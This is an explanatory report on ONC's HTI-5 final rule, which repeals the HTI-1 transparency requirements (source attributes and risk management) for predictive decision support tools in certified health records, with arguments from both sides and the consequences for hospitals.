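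The requirements remained in force while ONC considered removing them, and in 2026 Drummond Group advised vendors not to remove what they had built until a final rule appeared. ONC published that rule on October 28, 2026. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, reports that it eliminates the model cards. The rule is set to take effect 60 days after publication, when the disclosure requirements will have been in force for almost two years.

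## Why did ONC remove the requirements, and who objected?

The algorithm requirements had been in force for less than three weeks when President Trump took office on January 20, 2025. That day he revoked two of President Biden's executive orders, one on racial equity and one on AI safety, both of which ONC had cited when it finalized HTI-1. Three days later he told agencies to review what they had done under the AI order and to suspend, revise or rescind anything that conflicted with a policy of American dominance in AI. On January 31 he signed a broader order, "Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation", to reduce what companies spend complying with federal rules.

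ONC later cited these orders as grounds for repeal, but Biden's AI order and HTI-1 were only loosely linked. ONC acknowledged in the Federal Register that it had proposed the requirements more than six months before Biden signed that order. It argued that many of its assumptions and objectives had nevertheless matched the order's goals. The California Department of Justice (2026) objected, in a letter signed by Attorney General Rob Bonta, that orders alone could not justify the repeal. It cited court rulings that an agency carrying out a president's instructions must still defend its decision on the merits.

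The EHR Association, which represents vendors, asked for relief in an April 16, 2025 letter to ONC's acting head, Steven Posnack. It wrote that most clinicians lacked the time or technical background to use the source attributes while treating patients. It also said it was "simply unacceptable" that certified vendors faced rigorous requirements when many other technology companies in the field did not. The government was asking the public for deregulation ideas at the time, and one commenter wanted ONC to drop criteria that were "non-interoperability-focused, redundant, or valueless".

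ONC published its HTI-5 proposal on December 29, 2025, and took comments until February 27, 2026. It would remove 34 of the program's 60 certification criteria and revise seven, including the DSI criterion. ONC wanted to save money and to rebuild certification around FHIR, a standard that lets software request individual items of a patient's data. Certification would then focus on whether systems can exchange data and much less on what else the software does, so rules about disclosing how an algorithm works did not fit the plan.

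### What goes and what stays

ONC proposed to keep the DSI criterion's requirements that software support decision tools, but to remove its requirements that vendors explain those tools.

| Part of the DSI criterion | ONC's proposal, December 2025 |
|---|---|
| Source attributes: 31 for predictive tools, 13 for evidence-based ones | Remove |
| Users' ability to see and edit the attributes | Remove |
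| Risk analysis, mitigation and governance for predictive tools | Remove |
| Users' ability to activate evidence-based tools | Keep, without a reference to drug interaction checks, which another criterion covers |
| Users' ability to activate predictive tools | Keep, for fewer kinds of patient data |
| Clinicians' electronic feedback on evidence-based tools | Keep |
| Alerts that draw on information imported from another provider's records | Remove |

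Vendors had complained about the range of data their predictive tools had to support. The criterion referred to the government's whole core data set, which includes items that a model is unlikely to use, such as phone numbers. ONC proposed a shorter list that still included clinical notes.

ONC released the final rule on October 26, 2026, under a new National Coordinator, Thomas Keane. The repeal of the source attributes and risk management duties takes effect on December 28, according to Nonalgorithmic's blog post *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), which does not cover the smaller changes to the criterion. GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, a report to Congress by its audit agency, gives the same effective date for the rule, except for three amendments that take effect on January 1, 2027. Vendors owe their customers the disclosures until December 28.

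ONC dropped or delayed many of its other proposed changes after the comment period, but it did not change its mind about removing the model cards. *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that ONC removed 14 criteria instead of the proposed 34 and revised seven. ONC also put off its proposed changes to the rules against information blocking, which restrict practices that obstruct the sharing of patient records. *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements* (Landi, 2026) says that ONC "significantly scaled back its approach".

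Nonalgorithmic reports that a large majority of the public comments opposed removing the requirements. It gives no figures, and commenters are not a representative sample of hospitals or doctors. Still, the comments evidently gave ONC little political reason to go ahead, so the decision rested on its own arguments and those of the vendors.

The EHR Association (2026) welcomed the final rule, saying ONC had adopted several of its recommendations and taken its concerns about information blocking seriously. Leigh Burchell, who in 2023 had questioned ONC's use of certification, issued the statement as the association's chair. She did not mention the model cards. Tripathi does not appear to have commented publicly on their repeal.

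### Who was supposed to read the label?

ONC's main argument for the repeal was that the information had not proved useful. It had found no public evidence that anyone had opened a source attribute, or that the requirements had led a hospital to remove a deficient algorithm or test one on its own patients. In HTI-1's economic analysis, ONC had predicted savings of up to $3 billion over ten years from better sepsis models alone. It now said the benefits were "not being realized", and that it had been wrong to assume the information would help hospitals and clinicians choose tools.

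The American Medical Informatics Association, a society of more than 6,000 specialists in health data, replied that transparency mainly serves the people who evaluate AI for a whole health system, not the readers ONC was looking for (AMIA, 2026). These evaluators request model cards from current and prospective vendors, review them before adopting a tool, and advise clinicians on how to use it. Nonalgorithmic makes the same point about governance, procurement and safety teams, and adds that a hospital could later compare a tool's performance with what the vendor had promised.

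This is a good answer to the complaint that clinicians are too busy. It fits Tripathi's theory of informed buyers better than it fits ONC's 2023 claim that the attributes would help an individual user judge whether a tool suited a particular patient. It also doesn't answer all of ONC's argument, because ONC had found no evidence that administrators used the attributes either.

AMIA challenged that finding too. It asked what literature ONC had reviewed and how it had monitored the requirements, since without a clear method nobody could tell whether the policy had failed or ONC had failed to measure it. Vendors had supplied the information for less than a year when ONC proposed the repeal, which left very little time for hospitals to buy a tool, use it and find out whether the label helped, and even less for researchers to publish the results. AMIA said there was too little evidence to tell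 whether the requirements worked and asked ONC to keep them until there was more.

In August 2022, the California Department of Justice began an inquiry into how hospitals deal with racial and ethnic disparities when they use commercial algorithms. Many hospitals said they relied on vendors' assurances that the tools were ethical and unbiased. They generally could not see how vendors had built the models, and said that important information was often hidden as proprietary. Some had removed race from their data but reported no test of whether this reduced bias.

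The inquiry began more than two years before the requirements took effect, so these answers are better evidence that hospitals needed the information than that they used it once they had it. The same is true of the surveys that opponents of the repeal cited:

- The Coalition for Health AI, whose members include health systems and technology companies, collected more than 150 responses from its members in 2025. About 90% rated transparency as important.
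- In an American Medical Association survey published in February 2025, 78% of physicians said it would be useful to know how an AI tool's performance is monitored, and 72% said the same of validation data.

AMIA said its physician members would not trust a tool unless they could find out how its developer had trained it, even if they did not always look. If so, a label can be valuable even when almost nobody opens it, and counting views would miss that value. But the argument also sets a low standard for labels, since one full of vague entries might reassure doctors just as well.

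According to the California letter, 36 health systems, including Kaiser Permanente, have used the Coalition for Health AI's own model card. Bonta cited this as proof of demand, but a supporter of the repeal could equally cite it as a sign that large health systems can get the information without a federal mandate.

### Burden, investment and fairness to vendors

ONC also argued that the requirements were holding back the industry they were meant to help, citing developers who had told it that the work was burdensome and harmed innovation. Keane wanted certification to set a minimum standard "without becoming the ceiling", according to Nonalgorithmic.

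HHS estimates that HTI-5 will save $1.55 billion. The figure covers every change in the rule, so it does not show how much vendors will save from the removal of the algorithm requirements. That saving could be modest for vendors that have already built the fields. AMIA pointed out that they had already made this investment and that the remaining cost was maintenance, which it thought AI tools needed anyway. But if the requirements stayed, vendors would also have to write new entries for each new model they supplied, and the number of models is growing.

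The saving is harder to judge because ONC said in the proposal that it did not expect its removals and revisions to change how vendors' products behaved. It reasoned that for many of the criteria, vendors had been demonstrating the same functions for years, in some cases for over a decade. That is plausible for long-established functions, but much less so for disclosures that vendors had made for one year, under protest. Vendors will save little unless they stop making these disclosures, in which case hospitals will lose the information.

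On innovation, opponents repeated Tripathi's original argument that doctors will adopt AI faster if they can check it. The California letter added that hospitals have reason to doubt vendors' claims, and cited a 2024 settlement between the Texas attorney general and a company he had accused of making false claims about its health care AI. Neither side offered much evidence about investment. ONC relied on developers' reports when it discussed the DSI criterion, and the California letter reasoned that AI would work better without bias and that more hospitals would use it if they trusted it.

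The complaint about unequal treatment was stronger, since technology companies that sold models directly to hospitals didn't have to disclose anything. ONC agreed that its legal powers were too limited to treat similar products alike. It noted that it had tried to cover more of them in its April 2023 proposal, which it narrowed because vendors objected. The vendors had consistently wanted the duty to fall on whoever created a tool, but ONC had no power to impose it that way.

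Repeal treats the companies ONC regulates and those it does not equally, by requiring none of them to disclose. Bonta called this a "lowest common denominator" theory. He argued that because nearly all hospitals use certified software, ONC's standards influence the whole industry, including companies it does not regulate.

### What the FDA and the nondiscrimination rule cover

According to Nonalgorithmic, ONC also argued in the final rule that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and for the federal rule against discrimination in health care. In 2023, however, ONC had rejected the suggestion that this work belonged to the FDA.

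*The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026), a Regulatory Review essay critical of HTI-5, reports that the FDA had authorized more than 1,450 AI-enabled devices by the end of 2025, including 295 that year, and that randomized trials supported fewer than 2% of the cleared devices. But many of the decision support tools inside health records are not medical devices under the FDA's definition, so the agency never reviews them. AMIA warned that this gap was growing, because new FDA guidance in 2026 had narrowed the agency's oversight of decision support software. AMIA thought this made ONC's requirements more important.

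Nonalgorithmic concludes that the only federal protection left for those tools is the nondiscrimination rule that implements Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act. Section 1557 prohibits health care providers from discriminating against patients on grounds such as race, sex, age or disability. The rule requires providers to make reasonable efforts to identify which of the decision support tools they use in patient care take these characteristics as inputs.

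This duty falls on the hospital, which often did not build the tool and cannot inspect how it works. HTI-1 had required vendors to disclose whether their models used variables such as race, sex and date of birth, much of what a hospital needs to know to comply. The California Department of Justice therefore argued that repeal would make compliance "much more difficult". ONC was in effect relying on the nondiscrimination rule while removing a main source of the information hospitals need to follow it.

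The rule also covers only discrimination, so a sepsis model that performs equally badly for everyone would not violate it. The duty to identify tools applies to patient care, so a hospital could argue that a model that suggests billing codes falls outside it.

Checking a tool for sensitive inputs can also fail to reveal bias. The California letter describes an algorithm, studied by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues in 2019, that hospitals and insurers used to choose patients for extra care. It treated past spending as a measure of medical need. Black patients tended to have less access to care, so their care cost less and the algorithm underestimated how much help they needed. A hospital that checked only whether race was an input would not have found the problem. HTI-1's fairness fields might have revealed it, but only if the vendor had compared the scores with patients' health as well as their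 costs.

### What hospitals must now ask for

From December 28, hospitals that want the information will need the vendor's agreement to get it. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 attributes into their purchase contracts and to require them again with every model update. It singles out training data, validation and the monitoring plan. Contracts could also go further than HTI-1 by insisting on results from outside tests, which vendors were free to mark as unavailable, or a full list of a model's clinical inputs, which the rule never required.

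How much a hospital gets will depend on its bargaining power. A large health system with its own AI committee can probably negotiate these terms and may have the staff to check the answers. A small rural hospital may have to accept the vendor's standard contract. AMIA raised a related concern about HTI-5 as a whole, that vendors could sell functions once included in the certified product as optional extras, at prices smaller providers could not afford.

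AMIA also suggested that public or centralized collections of model cards would make products easier to compare, instead of leaving each hospital to gather the information from many sources. Contracts are likely to make comparison harder, because each hospital may ask different questions and any confidentiality terms would prevent it from sharing the answers.

Hospitals will also have to do more of the monitoring. The blog Nonalgorithmic notes that no federal rule will require vendors to keep tracking how a predictive tool performs after installation. HTI-1 had required only that vendors disclose their monitoring process and manage the risks they found. The blog recommends that hospitals record which alerts their staff override and which outputs they reverse.

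It illustrates the value of such records with WISeR, a Medicare pilot in six states that uses AI to help decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and the figure rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed the rest. A model card written before the pilot could not have included these figures. The public learned them because the government had kept records of the reviews and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued to obtain them.

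Hospitals also remain responsible under state law for the results of the algorithms they use. Bonta's office advised in 2025 that a provider could violate California law by double-booking patients because an algorithm predicted they would miss their appointments. Tripathi had used the same practice to explain why the rule was needed. A California hospital could be liable for a scheduling model that its record vendor no longer has to describe.
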